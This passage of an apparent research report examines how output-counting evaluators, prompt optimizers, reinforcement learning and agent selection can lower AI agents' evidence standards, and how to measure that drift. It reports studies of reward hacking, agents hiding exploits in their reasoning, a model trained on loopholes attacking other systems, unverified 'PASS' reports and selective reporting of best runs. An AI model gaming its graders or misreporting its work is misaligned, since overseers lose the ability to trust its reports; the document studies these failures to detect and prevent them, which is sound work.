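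A third case more closely resembles an agent lowering its standard of evidence. A software fault had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the evaluator counted this as an error. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions, and the agent stopped doing a check it had previously done well. The cause was a wrong label rather than a reward for output, but a loop that selects prompts by the number of findings could remove re-testing instructions in the same way.

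Restoring the old prompt would reverse these changes, but clearing the agent's context wouldn't, because the new prompt loads at the start of every conversation. Wahi later divided the work so that the optimizer could propose changes but not apply them, and added fixed rules that could reject a change even if a reviewing model approved it. Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes.

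Wahi's system also keeps some test cases hidden from the optimizer. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. This is reasonable evidence that the prompt was not just fitted to the visible cases. But if the same judge grades both groups, a preamble that raises the judge's scores without improving the output will raise both pass rates equally. Detecting this problem requires a different measure, such as the precision figure that exposed the inflated acceptance rate. These examples come from one engineer's field report, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases and pass rates from single runs, so they show what can happen but not how often.

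### Other agents' work as an example

An agent may inherit a bad precedent from work it did not do. *Inherited Goal Drift* tested several models in the stock simulation with profit as the assigned goal. Under 30 quarters of pressure, all except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. The researchers then gave the other models a record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and let them manage the portfolio for ten more.

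Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

A harder version used a record in which GPT-4o mini had pursued low emissions for 32 quarters and then failed to return fully to pursuing profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters. Most other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares. This may partly reflect a lack of thoroughness, since an agent can know its goal and still neglect to undo a predecessor's work.

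The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from a drifted record. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from an agent that had given in to pressure. The ranking task was simpler, which may have made the right action easier to find. The researchers ran each condition only five times.

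These experiments measured goals, and the models did much better without the inherited record, so clearing the context should remove most of the drift. But clearing it would not reverse an earlier agent's share purchases. Likewise, deleting old reports from the sales agent's memory would not withdraw untested findings that the company had already used.

Agents can pass on methods of cheating as well as goals. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studied this in coding agents. Some agents submitted code that exploited the scoring, but their written reasoning omitted the exploit or presented it as legitimate. The model could still recognize the methods as reward hacks, but it made excuses for them when it assessed its own work. As with the misleading data summaries in Oikonomou and Raonic's experiment, the model apparently recognized a standard that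 it did not apply.

The number of agents can matter too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents play a naming game. Each turn, two randomly chosen agents picked one of two words. Both gained points if their words matched and lost a smaller number if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five turns. To simulate large groups, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities.

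Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, but they could also reverse it or create a new one. Single agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", whereas groups of six or more settled on "gay". Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups, and beyond a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents for one model and word pair to about 10,000 for another.

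Clearing one agent's memory in the naming game would have little effect, because its partners would soon teach it the group's word again. Clearing every agent's memory would restart the process, but a large group would probably settle on the same word. A test of one sales agent may therefore not predict how 50 agents that read each other's reports will behave. However, the naming game rewards agreement, which a counting evaluator doesn't, and its agents choose among words, none of which is correct. It can't show whether a group would come to accept weaker evidence.

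### How text compares with weights and selection

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi also explains how changes to text differ from weight updates and from selection, in which the system keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs.

| | Weights | Selection | Persistent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | Which output the system keeps | Instructions, examples or memory |
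| What lasts | A new version of the model | The scorer and the selection procedure | A text file |
| What people can inspect | Parameters that are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choice among them | Every line added or removed |
| How errors in the score can spread | Rare behaviour can become common across many tasks | More candidates expose rarer scoring errors | A small edit can have a large effect on every later task |

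Selecting among a few outputs cannot make a rare behaviour common, but adding text to the prompt can. Suppose the model uses a certain shortcut in one of every 1,000 outputs. If the system draws four outputs and returns one with the shortcut whenever it can, the shortcut will appear in only about 0.4% of the returned outputs. A single line in the prompt that recommends the shortcut could make the model use it almost every time.

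A standard way to express this limit is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For the best of n outputs it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 0.64 for four outputs and 3.6 for a hundred. Limiting the length of a prompt provides no comparable guarantee about behaviour. Wahi stresses that distance alone does not determine the harm. A large change can be an improvement if the score is accurate in that direction, while a small one can be harmful if the model was already close to a shortcut.

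The methods also combine. In Liu's memory experiment, the evaluator's preference for length influenced which of four answers it chose. This alone would have affected only those questions, but storing the answers made them examples for another agent.

Text's main advantage is that people can read and restore it. But to undo the effects of a counting evaluator, the company would have to restore everything that may have changed, including the prompt, the memory, any stored probabilities and the files that agents share. If a fully restored agent still re-tested fewer findings than it did at the start, and chance couldn't explain the difference, the company would have to consider whether the task or the model had changed, since a model's provider can update its weights without telling the company.

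## How training and selection build a scoring rule into agents

Training a model on an agent's scores changes the model's weights, so restoring the agent's prompt and memory afterwards doesn't restore its old behaviour. Developers can produce a similar change in behaviour without training if they copy the agents that score best and delete the rest.

### From a score to a habit

Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle. The model attempts a task several times, the evaluator scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts. A common method called GRPO compares attempts at the same task and gives each one an advantage:

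advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The program makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the sales agent attempts the same day's work four times, checking everything in two attempts and nothing in the other two. With the averages from the 60-minute example, an evaluator that counts findings gives scores of 10, 10, 30 and 30. The careless attempts have an advantage of +1 and the careful ones −1, so training makes the agent more careless. If the evaluator instead adds a point for each true finding and deducts one for each false finding, the scores are 9, 9, 6 and 6, so the careful attempts have the advantage of +1 and the careless ones −1.

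Training can adapt a model to a scoring rule even if the model doesn't know the rule. If nothing the model reads mentions the rule, its behaviour changes only as weight updates accumulate. When the tasks and scoring rule stay the same throughout, this change is drift. It persists after the scoring stops because the weights stay as they are.

However, training can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning alone initially failed to elicit reward hacking in Qwen 3 models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) used tasks where passing the tests was the proxy and mathematical correctness was the true reward. When only 1% of the solutions a model was trained to imitate were hacks, the model learned to hack, and reinforcement learning then amplified this behaviour. The effect of training the sales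 agent on counts may therefore depend on whether its earlier training examples included a few careless reports.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Training on an imperfect reward often helps at first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model in place of human judgment and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers ranked by the large model, then optimized language models for the proxy scores. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

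They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and optimized models. The gold reward R followed one of two formulas:

best of n outputs: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects the early gain and β the strength of the later decline, and both depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak would come at the best of about 1,400 outputs. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Overoptimization doesn't require learning, since best-of-n selection leaves the model's weights unchanged.

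Normally distributed noise would only slow the rise in the gold reward, so the decline must come from a different kind of noise or from another of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms.

More preference data produced better proxies and less overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the data helps. In their simplified model, an optimized policy can gain at most

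σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the original one. K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%.

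A company that trains a judge on its staff's verdicts faces this limit. An evaluator that only counts output doesn't learn from verdicts, so more of them won't improve it. Training an agent against a count also may not raise the true reward, even at first. If the sales agent already uses all its time and checks everything, it can raise the count only by checking less.

### A geometric explanation

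In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) attribute the rise and fall to the limits on what an agent can do. Suppose the sales agent has eight hours a day and produces one finding per hour of analysis. The evaluator counts findings, but an hour of checking is worth twice as much to the company as an hour of analysis. At first the agent works only four hours.

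| Stage | Hours analysing | Hours checking | Count | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The day is full | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| The count is at its maximum | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

While the agent has idle time, training can make it do more analysis without doing less checking, so the count and the true value both rise. Once it has no idle time left, the count can rise only if the agent replaces checking with analysis. The true value then falls, even though the evaluator's rule has not changed.

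In the full theory, the hours become frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations form a many-sided shape, and the proxy and the true reward each define a direction in it. Inside the shape, following the proxy raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. At a boundary, the path has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Optimization reaches more boundaries as it continues, so there are more chances for this to happen.

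Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They also derived a rule that training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin(θ) times its steepest possible gain. Here θ is the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. In the sales example, the steepest gain is 1 finding per unit and θ is about 63 degrees, so the threshold is about 0.89. Filling the idle hours gains 1 per unit, but replacing checking with analysis gains only about 0.71, so training stops when the day is full.

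The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but on average between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule has to prevent a decline under every possible true reward within the angle, so it can stop training even when more training would have raised the actual one. For example, if an hour of checking were worth half as much as an hour of analysis, stopping at six findings would give the company a value of 7 when it could have had 8.

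The rule also fails if developers underestimate the angle. They could estimate it by having experts judge some of the work, so using an easily measured proxy safely may still require some expensive verification. Developers would also find it very hard to estimate how often a language model takes each action in every situation.

### A reward for countable features of legal writing

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on a reward close to a pure count. The model, Qwen3-8B, answered yes-or-no legal questions, and its instructions told it to end with the answer. The reward depended only on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length:

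reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each feature was measured in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped at three. A correct answer earned no extra reward. Training lasted 476 steps, with eight attempts at each of four questions per step.

The smoothed reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a true reward without using it in training, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The true reward stayed flat near zero. Results on 320 held-out questions were much worse.

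| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers among those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped answering. The curve stayed flat and didn't show this, because a model that guesses and a model that says nothing both score near zero. Based on the test figures, the true reward would have fallen from 0.10 to about 0.04 while correct answers fell by 43 percentage points. Anyone who watches a single measure of quality during training can miss a collapse like this.

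The model filled the available space with legal-sounding text. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept rising past that limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half. Because the answer had to come last, it was often cut off.

Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Their reward ignores whether a text contains an answer, so their proof that never answering is optimal shows only that it ties with answering when the texts are equally long and ornate. Testing the trained model with a higher length limit would help settle the question. The higher accuracy among the answers it did give is also weak evidence, because it rests on about 35 answers.

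The change fits the definition of drift better than most of the results so far. The instructions didn't mention the reward, and the task and scoring stayed the same. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% after 15 steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. The habit also persisted in tests that offered no reward.

It is less clear that the model's standard of evidence fell. Citations are supposed to support a claim, and the model produced ten times as many when the evaluator counted them without looking them up. In the smaller test, all 12 case names it produced passed a format check, and one name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. But Sahoo and Shenk did not establish which cases were real. They also trained only one model, once, and had no comparison model trained on correctness for the same number of steps.

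The proposed remedies, all untested, are to put the answer first, cap the reward for length and count only citations found in a case database. Correctness would also need enough weight in the reward. A bare "yes" or "no" scored about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so a correct answer would have to earn more than about 2 points to make a short response competitive. Adding a small bonus for correctness to a large reward for volume may therefore achieve little.

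### Learning to follow the grader

A model might learn a more general lesson than padding legal text, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at OpenAI and Apollo Research in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse.

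The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If 70% of the first copy's programs use it and 20% of the second's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If a model's use of the style had nothing to do with the grader, the gap would be zero.

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in successive versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. In two tests of honesty, the later version's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they measured a model that another group had trained to reward hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

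This complicates the question of whether scoring lowers standards. A model with a large grader gap could check its work carefully when the evaluator verifies it and carelessly when the evaluator only counts outputs. Its training would then make it respond more strongly to any scoring rule from the start, even if its checking never declined during a single job.

### Whether learned gaming spreads

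In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). In one version, they told four models what the loopholes were and not to use them. All four still learned to exploit the loopholes under most training settings.

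The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Most of the models misbehaved more than models given the same training with the loopholes closed, but the largest one hardly changed, and in another version of the experiment its misbehaviour decreased. Much of the overall increase came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. In some versions, the models first read invented documents describing the loopholes. Reading them increased misbehaviour in two models before they had earned any reward, so rewards can't account for all of the effect.

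In a larger experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that had known loopholes. The model learned to exploit the loopholes. In simulated tests, it also took seriously harmful actions to get a better score, including unauthorized attacks on other computer systems. Before this training, the model never made such attacks.

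The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no rewarded way to misbehave, so tests without a visible score could miss the change. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent security incidents. As Exame (2026) points out, they designed the experiment to study this behaviour under controlled conditions, so it doesn't show that agents in ordinary use behave this way.

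These studies rewarded models for exploiting loopholes, which is more blatant than filing an untested finding. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests a situation closer to that of a company that rewards results without checking claims. Two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority chose. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

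The trained models usually won more comparisons than the originals, but their messages were more likely to misstate the facts the models had been given or to cause other harm. Measured harms rose in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were both for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell. Instructions to stay truthful did not prevent these harms.

Some of the increases look larger than they are. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% under the simpler method, but only from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

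Even so, the experiment shows how a reward can teach a model to make unsupported claims without anyone intending it. The simulated customers had no reason to prefer false statements as such, but they chose between pitches without checking them against the product description. An evaluator that made this check could have rejected the unsupported claims before the model learned from them.

### How well countermeasures work

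*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares several remedies in a coding task and a medical conversation task. The researchers penalized attempts where they detected reward hacking, gave those attempts a negative reward, or used "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that the hack is allowed. A model that hacks with permission should be less likely to learn a general habit of breaking rules. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole.

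Using invented documents to teach a model that hacking is acceptable seems to work less well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The training did not protect the model from wider misalignment when it later learned to hack.

Penalties require somebody to detect the hack. For the sales agent, that would mean detecting findings it hadn't tested, which is much of what a verifying evaluator does. Inoculation doesn't need a detector, but it aims to stop a bad habit from spreading, and the agent may still file untested findings.

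### Selection without learning

Standards in a group can fall even if none of its members learns anything. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated competing laboratories, each with a fixed level of effort. More effort meant fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Each round had four steps:

- Each laboratory may start a study, and is less likely to do so the more effort it puts into each one.
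- It tests a hypothesis, which has a one in ten chance of being true.
- If the result is positive, the laboratory publishes it and earns credit.
- An old laboratory closes, and a copy of a successful one replaces it, with a small random change in its methods.

The false positive rate is W / (1 + (1 − W)e), where W is the chance of detecting a true effect and e is effort on a scale from 1 to 100. When W is 0.8, an effort of 75 gives a false positive rate of 5%, and an effort of 1 gives 67%. The table applies the model's formulas to 1,000 opportunities to start a study.

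| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 625 | 1,000 |
| True findings published | 50 | 80 |
| False findings published | 28 | 600 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the low-effort laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the high-effort one, so other laboratories copy its methods. Over many rounds, effort fell and the share of false findings rose, although no laboratory tried to cheat. Letting laboratories repeat each other's studies and penalizing those whose findings failed slowed the decline but did not stop it.

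A company could reproduce this process with agents. Suppose half its sales agents check everything and file 10 findings a day each, while the other half check nothing and file 30. If the company copies agents in proportion to their counts, the careless share grows from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96% over three rounds of copying. If it copies them in proportion to true findings minus false ones, the careful share grows instead, but more slowly, to 60%, 69% and 77%. The growth is slower because careful agents score 9 and careless agents score 6, a smaller ratio than 30 to 10.

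Copying only the best performer can undo the benefit of random audits. At a 10% audit rate, a single careless agent goes uncaught on about 29% of days, but at least one of ten such agents goes uncaught on about 97%. If the company copies each day's top scorer, it will nearly always copy a careless agent. A larger fine doesn't help, because the top scorer wasn't fined. The company could avoid this by comparing average scores over many days.

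The analogy with laboratories holds only if agents differ in how much they check, checking less raises the score the company uses to choose which agents to copy, and the copies inherit the habit. The last condition can easily fail. If two agents have the same weights, prompt and memory, and one happens to check less on a particular day, copying its weights and prompt won't make the copies check less. Copying a memory full of unchecked reports might, and so might copying a prompt that omits the instruction to re-test.

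Selection also needs a source of new variation to produce agents less careful than any already in the group. In the laboratory model, random changes supplied this variation. In a system of agents, it could come from a program that rewrites prompts or from agents that edit their own notes.

In the example with proportional copying, every careful agent that survives still checks everything, even though the average rate of re-testing when agents are scored by count falls from 50% to 4% in three rounds. That fall looks like rapid drift. The company could tell that the surviving careful agents had not changed only if it recorded which agent each copy came from and compared every agent with its own earlier behaviour.

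## Measuring a change in evidence standards over time

To track how an agent's evidence standard changes over time, a researcher needs several numerical measures, because the agent can lower its standard by running fewer tests, filing findings that no recorded analysis supports, or accepting weaker results. The invented figures below show five measures for a sales agent before and after 20 days under an evaluator that rewards output counts.

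| Measure | Day 5 | Day 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per finding | 12 checks for 10 findings, or 1.2 | 6 checks for 30 findings, or 0.2 |
| Findings with a recorded analysis behind them | 9 of 10, or 90% | 21 of 30, or 70% |
| Average stated confidence minus accuracy | 92% − 90% = 2 points | 85% − 60% = 25 points |
| Weakest evidence on which it files a finding half the time | Support in 4 of 6 quarters | Support in 2.5 of 6 quarters |
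| False-claim rate | 1 of 10, or 10% | 12 of 30, or 40% |

All five measures got worse here. In practice they can move in different directions, and each can change when the standard has not.

### Checks per claim

The number of checks per claim measures how much work the agent puts into testing, and it is the easiest measure to collect because the program that runs the agent can log every tool call. It also falls when the agent splits one well-tested finding into five claims, so the researcher should count distinct results as well as filed ones.

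The count of checks has to come from the log, since an agent may report checks that it did not run or that did not work. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined ten code fixes that agents in a live system had reported as done. For four of them, a program could not confirm that the code named in the report existed and was called where it should have been. Ten fixes are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a reported pass needs to be checked.

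More checking does not always mean a higher standard. In *Vestrum* (2026), an auditor that re-examined an agent's finished answers rewrote 82 of 120, repairing 5 and breaking 9. Another check compared each of the agent's notes with its source as the note was written, and during development it repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. What a check compares a claim with also matters. For example, a sales agent that replaces ten re-readings of its report with two tests on fresh data checks less often but applies a higher standard. Researchers should therefore record what each check compared the claim with.

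### Claims with recorded support

Support can be measured by tracing each claim back to a source or experiment. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviGraph*, did this for AI systems that run experiments and write research papers. Their own system links each hypothesis to an experiment, the experiment to a finding and the finding to a claim. It writes the paper only when every claim it has kept has a complete chain behind it. They then measured the finished papers in two ways:

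claim support rate = claims traceable to the research run / all claims in the paper

experimental data consistency = reported values that match the records / all reported values

| System | Claim support rate | Experimental data consistency |
|---|---|---|
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |

NanoResearch came first on data consistency and last on claim support. Its papers nearly always copied numbers correctly, but only about one claim in seven could be traced to the research. The sales agent could similarly report, correctly, that 31% of customers with a late delivery ordered again, then claim without any analysis that the others had lost trust in the company.

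The low support rates partly reflect how Ren and colleagues count claims. A language model extracts the claims from each paper, and the list varies from run to run. The list can include broad statements that are hard to trace to any experiment, so they regard the absolute rates as conservative. Such statements can also distort measurements of change over time. If the extractor finds 20 claims in the sales agent's day 5 report and 10 have support, the rate is 50%. If the agent later adds ten sentences of general commentary to an otherwise identical report, and the extractor counts each as an unsupported claim, the rate falls to 33%. The researcher can reduce this problem by requiring the agent to list its findings separately and counting only those.

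An agent can also report selectively and still have a high support rate. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no disclosure of the selection. Every number in such a report may match a real experiment. Rerunning the code, as the system in *Beyond the Text* (2026) does, can expose irreproducible results, but rerunning a lucky analysis on the same data may give the same result. To detect selection, the researcher needs to know how many analyses the agent ran for each one it reported.

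### Confidence and false claims

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy shows whether an agent overrates its findings, but not how much support it requires before filing them. If an agent files findings it considers 60% likely and 60% of them are true, the gap is zero even though the agent's standard of evidence is low.

Stated confidence may also have little to do with the evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a single session in which the model Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results and three made-up claims about the research project in the same confident tone. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a broader test of 22 models on medical claims with four grades of evidence. The researchers could recover the grade from a model's internal activity but not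 from its answer when asked for the grade. A change in stated confidence may therefore reflect a change in how the agent talks rather than in its standards of evidence.

The false-claim rate is closer to what the company cares about, but it depends on the data as well as the agent. Suppose the sales agent files every relationship that passes a certain test, which 80% of real relationships and 5% of spurious ones pass. If half the relationships it tests are real, about 6% of its filed findings will be false. Once it has found the obvious ones and only one in twenty of the remainder is real, about 54% of the findings it files using the same test will be false.

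Someone also has to decide which claims are false, and a rater's approval is a poor substitute for checking. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between customer service agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed to do what the customer needed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. A language model judge that could see the goal and the tool calls did better on a larger set, where the agent had failed in 20% of the conversations the judge accepted, compared with about 40% of the whole set.

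Even an informed judge will pass some failed work. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) reduced a judge's false-pass rate, the share of failures it credits as successes, from 17.3% to 11.5% on one benchmark by deriving the judge's instructions from labelled examples. The difference was only three cases. If a judge passes 17.3% of false claims and makes no other errors, a false-claim rate of 40% would appear as 33%. As long as the judge stays the same, a rise in the rate will still be visible, but it will look smaller than it is.

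### Estimating the threshold of assertion

The most direct measure is the weakest evidence on which the agent will still file a claim. To find it, the researcher gives the agent findings with different amounts of support and records which ones it files. Suppose each finding comes with the results of the same test in six separate quarters, and the evidence score E is the number of quarters that support it. The agent sees 20 different findings at each score. The researcher then fits a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape:

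probability of filing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − τ)))

The threshold τ is the score at which the agent files half the findings. The slope a measures how sharply the agent distinguishes strong evidence from weak. In the invented data below, the E columns give the number of findings filed out of 20.

| | E = 1 | E = 2 | E = 3 | E = 4 | E = 5 | E = 6 | Slope a | Threshold τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
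| Day 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Day 25, agent A | 2 | 6 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Day 25, agent B | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

With a = 1.5 and τ = 4, for example, the formula gives a probability of 0.82 at a score of 5, or about 16 findings out of 20. The standard error of the threshold is about 0.2 for day 5 and for agent A, so agent A's fall from 4.0 to 2.5 is much too large to be due to chance.

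Agent A now files 22 weakly supported findings (those scoring 1 to 3) and agent B files 17, compared with 5 on day 5. Only agent A's evidence standard has fallen. Agent B's threshold has not moved, but it has become worse at telling strong evidence from weak, perhaps because its context is full, so it also rejects more of the well-supported findings.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study when models think an action is warranted. The researchers asked models, for instance, whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, and used a fixed rule to calculate how strong the case for acting was. Fitting the curve to 44 models separated poor judgment from reluctance to act, which an accuracy score combines. On an existing benchmark, two models had almost the same accuracy even though one rarely used a tool and the other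 used it in most cases.

The estimate can be wrong because some models are biased towards answering "no", which looks like a high threshold. Dong and colleagues detected this bias by reversing the question, so that "no" meant acting. If the sales agent's threshold is 4.0 when the question is "Would you file this?" and 3.0 when it is "Would you hold this back?", its threshold on the evidence is the average, 3.5, and its bias towards "no" is half the difference, 0.5. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the bias accounted for most of the apparent caution.

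The curve may also fit badly. Nine of the 21 models with a well-estimated threshold never said "yes" even half the time, so their thresholds were points on the fitted curve that their answers never reached. The models' answers also depended on whether an action would help, but hardly on how much it would help. Before fitting a curve, the researcher should check that the agent files more findings as the evidence gets stronger. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same requirement to establish that a model's choices follow the evidence at all.

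A model's threshold on Dong and colleagues' questions did not consistently predict its threshold on other benchmarks, so the findings used to test an agent should resemble its real work. Researchers should also test the agent both with evidence they supply, to measure how much support it accepts as sufficient, and with a database where it must decide what to run, to measure how much support it looks for. An agent that has stopped re-testing to save time may still reject a poorly supported finding when shown the evidence.

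### A schedule for the measurements

These tests work best as neutral probes, which are standard tasks that the researcher gives the agent at intervals to measure its behaviour. The tasks are identical in all conditions, and the evaluator under study does not score them. Because the probes stay equally difficult, they are easier to compare over time than the agent's daily work.

A probe could change the agent, for example by reminding it to look at evidence. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by saving the state of an AI coding session, starting a copy from that point, asking the copy a question and then discarding it. They did this at 12 points in a session of 9,643 steps without affecting the original session. For the sales agent, the copy needs its own duplicate of the memory, files and database so that it can't write to anything the original later reads.

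| Days | What the agents do | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Work without a score | Baseline, with probes on days 1, 3 and 5 |
| 6 | Learn the rule, which is counting for some agents and verifying for others | Scored work and probes, before the first score arrives and again in the evening |
| 7 to 25 | Work under the same rule on the same kind of task | Scored work every day, probes every three days |
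| 26 to 30 | All work under the same verifying evaluator, with one copy of each agent keeping its memory and another starting without it | Scored work and probes on days 26 and 30 |

The baseline has to show how much the results vary by chance. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation in two models by running each prompt 20 or 30 times with no intervention. Detecting small changes takes many more runs. A researcher needs about 90 independent probes before and 90 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of findings that an agent re-tests. A fall from 50% to 45% requires about 1,600 before and 1,600 after. Copying the agent makes it practical to run this many probes, but the results still describe only that agent.

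The researcher needs to measure the scored work as well as the probes because the agent may treat them differently. If the agent stops re-testing only where it earns points, its daily work will change immediately but its probe results won't. If the probe results also drop on day 6, before any score has arrived, the new rule has affected work it doesn't apply to.

In the final phase, every agent has the same evaluator, so a difference between agents previously rewarded for output counts and those previously rewarded for verified work cannot be an immediate response to different rules. The researcher should announce the new rule in the latest message to each agent so that none misses it.

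| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Scored work changes on day 6 and then stays level | Immediate response |
| Probe results or scored work keep changing between days 6 and 25 | Drift, if the other explanations below fail |
| The groups behave alike from day 26 | No carry-over, whatever happened before |
| The groups differ on day 26 with memory but not without it | Carry-over through the agent's notes or old work |
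| The groups differ even without memory | Carry-over through the weights or through something else that the researcher did not reset |
| The groups differ on day 26 but not on day 30 | Carry-over that fades under the new evaluator |

If the weights were fixed and a difference remains when the agent runs without its memory, the researcher should look for leftover files, rewritten instructions or a change of model.

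### False signs of drift

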